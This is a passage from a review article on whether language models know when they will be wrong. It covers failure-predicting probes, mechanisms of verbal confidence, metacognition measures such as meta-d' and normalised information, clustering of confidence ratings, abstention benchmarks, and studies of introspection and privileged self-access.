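| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 (0.56–0.60) |

On trivia, the text-only classifier outperformed the probe for five of the six models. A high AUROC there is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to the model, since much of the same prediction can be made from the question's wording alone. The probe did better on other subjects, where something it had learned from trivia still applied. The text-only classifier had presumably learned which kinds of trivia question tend to go wrong, which was little help with cities and no help with arithmetic.

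Stated confidence predicted success poorly almost everywhere. In several cases its AUROC was almost exactly 0.50, as happens when a model gives nearly every question the same rating. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where stated confidence reached 0.913, above the probe's 0.835. Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of the six models, and its probe was the best on trivia and medals.

None of the methods did well on GSM8K, and more training data did not help. On other material, 160 trivia questions were enough to train a fairly good probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set. The trivia probes worked on simple sums, so arithmetic alone cannot be the obstacle. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the activations do contain information about success on word problems. But the weights learned from different narrow sets of questions mostly pointed in unrelated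 directions, so some of those probes had probably learned cues peculiar to one set. The trivia probe seems to measure something like whether the model has a fact available, which is weak evidence of whether it will complete a chain of steps.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt demanded an answer. These questions had lower probe scores than the ones the models tried and got wrong. The low scores are partly due to the probe's training, in which "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, but that does not explain why they were lower than the scores for other wrong answers. The probe may therefore be detecting something close to confidence. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring mistakes was giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

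### How hard people find a problem, and how often the model solves it

A probe trained on mathematics does better on mathematics, but it might predict failure just by detecting problems that everyone finds hard. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* with American Mathematics Competitions problems, which have difficulty ratings based on the results of large numbers of school students. They ran each model several times on every problem to find its success rate. Then they trained one probe to predict the human rating and another to predict the model's success rate, both from activations recorded before the answer.

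The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the true ranking of the problems. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with three settings for how long it reasons. The text-only predictor used the words in the problem.

| | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human difficulty**, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
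| **Human difficulty**, text only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| **Model's success rate**, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Model's success rate**, text only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

For every model, it was easier to predict from the activations how hard people find a problem than how often the model itself solves it. Noisy measurement could explain part of this gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B only five times on each problem, so its measured success rate could take just six values. But they ran the Qwen models 50 times on each problem, and the gap was still more than 0.2.

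The probe for the model's own success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did at all three settings. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. This makes sense if longer reasoning lets the model solve many problems that students find hard.

### What longer reasoning does to the signal

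For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained probes to predict whether the model's most common answer in five attempts at each problem would be right. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

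One explanation is that the outcome depends on work the model has not yet done. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that recall and reasoning differ in this respect, because whether a problem can be solved may become clear only during the attempt. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a mistake or make a new one, and activations recorded beforehand cannot contain the result.

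Another explanation is that when a model solves nearly everything, there are few failures to predict and its success rates bunch together near the top. The text-only predictor supports this explanation, since its correlation with the model's success rate also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, although the problems had not changed. Having so few failures also makes the AUROC figures unreliable. One of the three sets had only 30 test problems, and at the high setting the model got all but two of them right, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked two failures.

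It is also unclear whether the information disappears or just takes a more complicated form. At the high setting, a small neural network using the same activations reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe, which suggests that the information was still there. But in predicting success rates on the competition problems, the small network's correlation was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

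If a model's success becomes clearer as it works, a probe should predict it better from activations during the reasoning. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked probe scores as seven models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. The average scores for right and wrong answers began to separate as the models moved from reading the problem to reasoning about it. A probe that predicts poorly before the reasoning starts may therefore still give a useful warning later.

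Longer reasoning may also make a model worse at judging a finished answer. Liu and colleagues' survey cites *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) for this claim. The paper reports five experiments on 17 models from five series, which measured, item by item, how well each model told its correct inferences from its incorrect ones. According to the survey, long reasoning raised accuracy but weakened this self-assessment. Training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones also weakened it, and in some series the smallest reasoning model was the best judge of its own answers. Sha and colleagues suggest that many intermediate steps help a model reach an answer but make the answer harder to evaluate. All five experiments used digit-manipulation tasks, so the result may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

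Evidence from science questions points the other way. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that answers with longer reasoning were less often right, and that models, especially DeepSeek-R1, appropriately stated lower confidence in them. But this compares the same model's answers to different questions, and harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so it does not show what would happen if the model reasoned for longer about the same question. Length is also an imperfect sign that a model is struggling, since GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard even when it could solve them reliably.

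### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Even a successful probe cannot show that the model uses the information in its activations. Researchers train the probe using answers they know to be right or wrong, and the model may not do the same calculation. An outside system can still use the probe's predictions, whether or not the model does. Lugoloobi and colleagues used such predictions to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning setting. On a standard mathematics test, they matched the accuracy of the most expensive combination at about 70% lower cost.

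To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this for stated confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question and Gemma's own short answer, followed by a line break, instructions to rate the answer, and a final colon after which Gemma gave its rating. Gemma might work out the rating at the colon, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete and look up the result later. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the rating instructions that follow.

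Several experiments supported the second account:

- **Pushing the activations.** Shifting activity at the line break towards a pattern typical of high or low confidence moved the rating in the same direction. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25. The same treatment at the colon worked best later, at layers 30 to 35, and one token after the line break it did nothing.
- **Swapping them.** When Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break activity from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the high rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were the same as before.
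- **Cutting connections.** In a shorter version of the prompt, they stopped the colon from drawing on the question and answer directly. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

Most of these effects were partial. In the original, longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could pass through the many tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore consider the stored evaluation the main source of the rating, but not necessarily the only one. They found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

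Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, so the ratings reflected more than those probabilities. Yet the ratings were less accurate than the average token probability alone, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The 0.75 is at the top of the range that Ackerman found for other models on harder questions.

The experiments also tested the last token before the answer, where probes for coming success read the model's activity. A probe there could explain about 20% of the variation in Gemma's later ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break, but changing the activity at that token had no effect on the ratings. At least in this model, then, some information about confidence can be read before the answer but has no detectable effect on the later rating. It could still affect other behaviour, such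 as whether the model attempts an answer at all, so each behaviour has to be tested separately. In the separate abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, changing Gemma's activity did change how often it declined to answer.

### Why stated confidence runs high

Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, and a stored evaluation of the answer does not explain why. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in two small models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. When a model had answered a question wrongly, they asked it to rate that answer and, in an otherwise identical prompt, the correct one. In some cases the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own. They traced which parts of the network were responsible for the difference.

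Researchers found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that pushed ratings up. Removing less than 0.6% of the network's connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones on two sets of factual questions. Largely the same components were involved across different sets of questions, and they responded to the answer in the prompt mostly regardless of whether it was correct. The high ratings therefore look more like a general tendency to express confidence than a mistaken judgement about particular answers.

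Weakening these components made the ratings much better calibrated. On one set of factual questions, Llama's expected calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020. But the ratings may have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A gentler adjustment left a larger calibration error (0.063) but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). Since the Brier score combines calibration error with resolution, the stronger adjustment must have reduced the ratings' resolution. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not have done this, so the adjustment probably moved the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together.

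Zhao and colleagues' result and the one for Gemma could both hold if a model evaluates its answer and other components then inflate the rating. But nobody has shown this in a single model, and Gemma 3 27B is about nine times the size of the models in which Zhao and colleagues found the inflation.

### Can models report or steer their own activations?

When a model states its confidence, it reports on one narrow part of its internal state. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can report on their activations more generally. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it.

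Li and colleagues gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a series of sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations while reading it. To set the labels, the researchers chose a direction in activation space, measured how far each sentence's activations lay along it, and split the results into high and low. The prompt never described the direction, so the model had to infer from the examples what the labels meant and then label a new sentence.

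The models' accuracy improved with more examples. They did best when the direction corresponded to something meaningful, in this case whether the behaviour was moral. They also did better on directions along which their activations varied more. They still fell well short of an ideal observer with full access to the activations. The pattern was similar when Li and colleagues asked the models to produce a sentence that would earn a given label. The researchers concluded that models can report and control only a small part of their internal activity.

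The weakness of this design is that a model can also learn the labels from the sentences themselves. If label 1 mostly goes with immoral behaviour, a model can label a new sentence by judging the behaviour, without reading its own activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objects that the experiments did not ensure privileged access and so do not rule out superficial explanations. The objection applies most strongly to the success with the moral direction, because its labels are the easiest to guess from the text.

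A better way to test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states is to change its activations and keep the text the same. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could report which of two conflicting beliefs was dominant in their activations. The experimenters inserted activity representing the opposite belief without changing the prompt. The models' reports shifted, which would not have happened if they had depended on the text alone. This is evidence that reports can depend on internal states, though a report that responds to a state may still describe it poorly.

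*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates three ways a model told to control its activations could move a score based on them in the target direction. The model might learn from the feedback which sentences score well, which requires no access to its activations. It might choose sentences by consulting its activations. Or it might change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. Having a different model write the sentences rules out the second explanation, because the writer has no access to the activations being scored. The control that remained was limited, as the title indicates.

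Li and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about competence, since the meaningful direction in their experiments concerned morality. A model that can learn to report whether a sentence moved its activations along a moral direction may still be unable to report the activity that a probe uses to predict the model's next mistake.

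## How much information does the signal carry?

The signal is coarse but strong enough to be useful. When four small models answered trivia questions, their token probabilities removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right. Stated ratings are also coarse, because models use only a few round numbers on the scale. Signal strength is hard to measure, particularly when comparing models that differ in accuracy.

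### Why AUROC favours the more accurate model

Suppose a model has to classify a film review as positive or negative. Psychologists analyse two-way decisions like this with signal detection theory, which treats the evidence in each review as a single number. The model answers "positive" if the number is above a cutoff and "negative" if it is below. The further the number is from the cutoff, the more likely the answer is to be right.

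The numbers for positive and negative reviews form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well the model tells the two kinds of review apart:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

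Suppose a model puts its cutoff midway between the curves and bases its confidence entirely on how far the evidence is from that cutoff. If its d′ is 1, it is right 69% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of about 0.66. If its d′ is 2, it is right 84% of the time and the AUROC is about 0.80. The model uses all the evidence it has in both cases, so it is equally good at judging itself. A difference in AUROC can therefore come entirely from a difference in ability at the task.

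The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau designed meta-d′ to correct for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75. A model that uses all its evidence when rating its confidence has an M-ratio of 1.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that researchers should use this method on AI systems wherever it applies. They gave three models three two-choice tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, whether a sentence comes from speech or writing, and whether a sentence has had a "the" deleted. Each model judged 10,000 or 20,000 texts per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

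| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive or negative** | d′ | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| | M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| **Speech or writing** | d′ | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| | M-ratio | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| **Missing "the"** | d′ | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | M-ratio | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
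| | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's AUROC varied between 0.73 and 0.87 across the tasks, but its M-ratio hardly changed. The differences in AUROC mainly reflected how well GPT-5 did the tasks, rather than how well it judged its own competence. Over all nine combinations, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. AUROC and M-ratio can also rank results differently. For example, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging positive and negative texts than Mistral had when judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

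All nine M-ratios were below 1, so every model failed to use some of its evidence when rating its confidence. AUROC is more relevant than the M-ratio for deciding which answers to check. Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 on the missing "the" seems respectable, but its AUROC there was 0.55, so sorting its answers by confidence would be barely better than sorting them at random. The M-ratio helps explain whether a poor AUROC comes from poor self-judgement or from a lack of evidence. It is an imperfect guide to this because it is not fully independent of ability, according to recent findings noted by Servajean and Servajean.

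### Why the ratio fails on open questions

A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no two alternatives to choose between, so there is no ordinary d′ to divide meta-d′ by. Researchers can still apply the method by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item, and high or low confidence as the model's response. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that the M-ratio then loses its meaning. Here d′ and meta-d′ are both calculated from the same table of confidence against correctness, and both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

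If a model's confidence forms bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, its M-ratio is 1 however far apart the curves are, so a model whose confidence is nearly useless gets the same M-ratio as one whose confidence is excellent. An M-ratio other than 1 mainly shows that the curves differ in width. In Cacioli's data, ranking the models by M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by the relative widths of their curves, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

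This leaves little disagreement between the two papers. Cacioli's objection does not apply to two-way tasks, so it does not affect Servajean and Servajean's M-ratios. They, in turn, accept that relabelling open answers as right or wrong may break the method's assumptions. M-ratios from trivia or mathematics questions are weak evidence of how efficiently a model judges itself.

### Measuring confidence in bits

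For open questions, Cacioli uses a measure adapted from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. It is the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that disappears once the confidence is known. If a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

$$H = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This is 1 bit when the model is right half the time and 0 when it is always right or always wrong. Normalised metacognitive information is then

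$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})} = \frac{H(\text{correct}) - H(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, and $H(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence})$ is the average uncertainty that remains among answers with the same confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right. It has high confidence in 50 answers, 40 of them right, and low confidence in the other 50, 10 of them right. Without knowing the model's confidence, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 1 bit. Once the confidence is known, an answer has either an 80% or a 20% chance of being right, and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits in both cases. The confidence removes 0.28 bits out of 1, so the normalised information is 0.28. A signal can be quite useful even when this value looks low. Here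 the AUROC is 0.80, and keeping only the high-confidence answers would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%.

Dividing by the entropy matters because a model that is right 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to remove. But normalised information does not replace the M-ratio on two-way tasks, because it corrects for how many errors a model makes but not for how much evidence the model has for spotting them. The two ideal models described earlier, with a d′ of 1 and 2, would score about 0.06 and 0.19, although both use all their evidence.

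### What the probabilities of four small models reveal

Cacioli applied the measure to four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at seven temperature settings, for 224,000 answers in total. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, sorted into eight groups. Some information appears by chance in any finite sample, so Cacioli estimated this amount by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times, then subtracted it.

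The table shows results on the trivia questions at a temperature of 1. The withdrawn figures come from an earlier version of the paper with faulty marking.

| Model | Accuracy | Normalised information | AUROC | Accuracy, withdrawn | Information, withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.85 | 42.8% | 0.292 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.83 | 54.3% | 0.276 |
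| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.79 | 42.7% | 0.328 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.76 | 60.0% | 0.143 |

The best signal carried about twice as much information as the worst. On Natural Questions, all four signals were weaker, between 0.085 and 0.157. The new measure and AUROC ranked the models identically on each set of questions, so they led to the same conclusions in this study.

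The differences matter if someone uses the probabilities to decide which answers to keep. Keeping the half with the highest probabilities raised accuracy from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma, which started ahead and ended slightly behind. Gemma had less room to improve, but it also achieved a smaller share of its possible gain, 47% against 59%.

The signal was weakest on science and technology for every model. Gemma's normalised information was 0.079 on science and technology and 0.275 on popular culture, so an average across topics would overstate how informative its confidence is on scientific questions. Temperature mattered less than topic. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 made the answers less accurate but changed the information in the signal little for three of the four models. The Llama base model's signal became more informative.

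### A finding that came from the marking

The first two versions of the paper marked answers with a program that looked for an exact match to an accepted answer, or a very similar string. The program often rejected correct answers that were part of a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Mistral, the wordiest model, had the most correct answers rejected.

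The grading errors also made Mistral's confidence look better than it was. Correcting them lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792, probably because the signal was partly separating short answers from long ones, with the wrongly rejected long answers having lower average probabilities than the short answers that the program accepted.

With the faulty marks, ranking the four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by information, so Cacioli reported that less accurate models monitored themselves better. The July 2026 version withdraws this finding. The rank correlation is now −0.80 on trivia, which means little with only four models, and zero on Natural Questions. Human judges found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected program still rejected were right. This rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4, so the models' exact order is still uncertain.

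*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) makes a similar claim after testing 20 models from six companies. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by 39 percentage points, while several Gemini models kept nearly everything. Cacioli describes the ranking by accuracy as roughly the reverse of the ranking by selective withdrawal. But among the 12 models whose ranks the paper lists, the rank correlation is only about −0.2. This leaves little evidence that weaker models are generally better at judging their own answers.

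Another earlier paper should be read with similar caution. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions in two number formats, one of which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. The order of four subjects by M-ratio was completely different between the formats, with arts and literature moving from last (0.61) to first (1.54). The order by AUROC did not change, and Cacioli concluded that AUROC is the safer measure when the format may differ.

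That advice is reasonable, but the paper gives weak evidence that the format caused the reordering. It uses M-ratios on open questions, a method Cacioli later rejected. An M-ratio is also unstable when d′, its denominator, is small, and all the d′ values were below 0.9. The ratios changed even when the format stayed the same. In the compressed format, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects (0.79) on an earlier set of questions and the highest (1.35) on the new set. Noise could explain much of the pattern. Cacioli had chosen science for extra training because of the first result, and the training did not improve meta-d′.

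### Ratings that settle on round numbers

Models make hardly any fine distinctions when asked for a rating from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on exam questions, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings accounted for 78% to 92% of the ratings it gave, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values.

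| Model | Commonest rating | Share of answers with it | Accuracy of those answers | Share with the top three ratings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 0.74 |

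Ratings that take only a few values can still separate right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. But a user who wants to check only the most doubtful tenth of the answers may find no rating cutoff that isolates them. Gemini gives 68% of its answers a rating of 100, so the ratings can't show which of those answers are wrong.

The clustering seems to come partly from the models' habits in choosing numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's ratings were still multiples of five. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings crowded closer to the top instead of spreading over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

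Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. On the exam questions, GPT-5.2's ratings varied more with this scale than with the longer one, with an entropy of 2.85 bits compared with 1.48. Averaged over the three sets of questions, the model's expected calibration error fell from 0.08 to 0.05, and the other five models also improved.

The evidence that the shorter scale improves discrimination is less convincing. It consists of rises in meta-d′ and the M-ratio, which Dai and Wang calculate from how often right and wrong answers receive high ratings, the practice Cacioli criticises. The result also depends on where "high" begins. With a cutoff of 0.9, only a rating of 10 counts as high on a scale from 0 to 10, but both 19 and 20 do on a scale from 0 to 20. The differences are also small. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92, but its results for the three sets of questions on the longer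 scale average 1.79, not the reported 1.84. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but its benefit needs checking on the task at hand.

### How often the models of autumn 2026 decline to answer

For newer models, the main public figures concern abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, out of all questions. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

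Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers about 9%. This makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%, so even the leading model gives a wrong answer more often than it holds back when it does not know. On the previous version, in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and had a net score of 43. The two results are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. However, these changes lowered most models' scores, so they probably do not explain Fable 5.2's higher one.

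A low hallucination rate does not by itself show self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, but the third lowest, at 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. To show that a model abstains on the right questions, a test would also have to measure how often the model would have answered the declined questions correctly.

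A change in how readily a model answers can also change its results without improving its signal. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

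## Is it knowledge of itself or a guess at how hard the question is?

The signal seems to be mostly a guess at how hard the question is for language models in general. The models Ackerman tested relied partly on visible cues of difficulty, which already raised this possibility. A small part of the signal appears to be specific to the model that produces it, but researchers have found that part for factual questions and not for mathematics. The best way to test whether a signal is self-knowledge or a guess at difficulty is to compare models with one another.

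### What each explanation predicts

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, helps to separate the two explanations. In its simplest form, the chance that model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly depends only on the model's ability $a_m$ and the question's difficulty $d_q$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_m - d_q)}}$$

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, and 88% when ability is 2 units higher. *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) recommends estimating difficulty separately before judging how well a model assesses itself. Otherwise, low confidence could mean either that the model misjudges itself or that it correctly rates the question as hard.

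The formula leaves out each model's particular strengths and gaps. A model might know Polish history unusually well for its general ability, or be unusually bad with dates. General ability is the same for every question a model answers, so it can't help distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A signal that does distinguish them must carry information about question difficulty, the model's particular strengths and gaps, or both.

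A guess at difficulty can look very much like self-knowledge. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 40, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on 10. Both base their ratings on the same guess at difficulty, giving a 9 to the questions both get right, a 1 to those both get wrong, and a 5 to the 20 that only one gets right. A's ratings have an AUROC of 0.98, because its right answers are rated higher than its wrong ones in 2,400 of 2,500 pairs and tie in the other 100. But on the 20 questions that only one model gets right, the AUROC is 0.5, because they all have the same rating.

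If a model's ratings reflect knowledge of itself, it should predict its own failures better than an outsider with the same evidence, especially on contested questions. Models with different strengths should also give different ratings. If the ratings instead reflect a shared guess at how hard each question is, an outsider should predict the failures just as well, and models should rank the questions in much the same order whatever their abilities.

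### What counts as privileged access?

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a strict standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, under which a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which proposed a "lightweight" definition that requires only that a report is accurate and that the internal state helped to cause it.

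Song and colleagues object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now correctly say that they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

One study tested for self-knowledge using temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then classified their own temperature as high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than other models were, and none did better than chance.

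A model's report of its own temperature setting is a clear example of a report based on public evidence, but it is weak evidence about how models judge their competence. Software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can detect the setting only through the words already chosen. But its uncertainty about an answer can affect its activations directly.

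The standard also changes how to read the neurofeedback experiments, in which models learned to predict labels based on their own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers matched the models' predictions using only the input to the first layer. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations instead, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always choosing the more common label. Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't sufficient for introspection, which they think requires the model to represent its own states as such. Even without such a representation, though, a rating that uses private information about coming errors would be useful.

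### Can a model predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

After training, some models can draw on knowledge of themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted properties of the first model's answers to new sets of hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer, without writing out any reasoning.

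| Model being predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage runs in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable. More training didn't close the gap either. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving at 35.2%, after about 10,000 examples.

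Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, the model's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. A long answer, such as a film review, would be too much to simulate in one step, which would explain why the models did badly on long answers.

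Even this ability is limited. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence Llama's answers (74.5% correct, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o). Predicting an answer is also easier than predicting whether it will be right. A model that would name James Monroe as the third US president could correctly report that the second letter of its answer is "a" without detecting that the answer is wrong.

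Another objection, from Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, is that a model may predict itself well merely because it resembles itself. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behaviour just as well as Llama did.

They therefore tested 21 open-weight models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences that differed slightly in grammar, they measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability and asked it directly which was better. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near-identical model.

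The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation between its replies and the probabilities of a near-identical model. The correlation was lower only between clearly unrelated models, by about 0.03. Once the analysis accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's replies followed its own probabilities slightly less closely than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result, even for random strings of words with no right answer.

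The two studies are compatible, because the grammar study did no training, and before training most of the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted themselves no better than a simple baseline. Training may therefore create models' ability to predict themselves, or teach them to use information they already have. But *Looking Inward* had no near-identical comparison model, so it can't show how much of a model's advantage in predicting itself is unique to that model and how much its close relatives would share.

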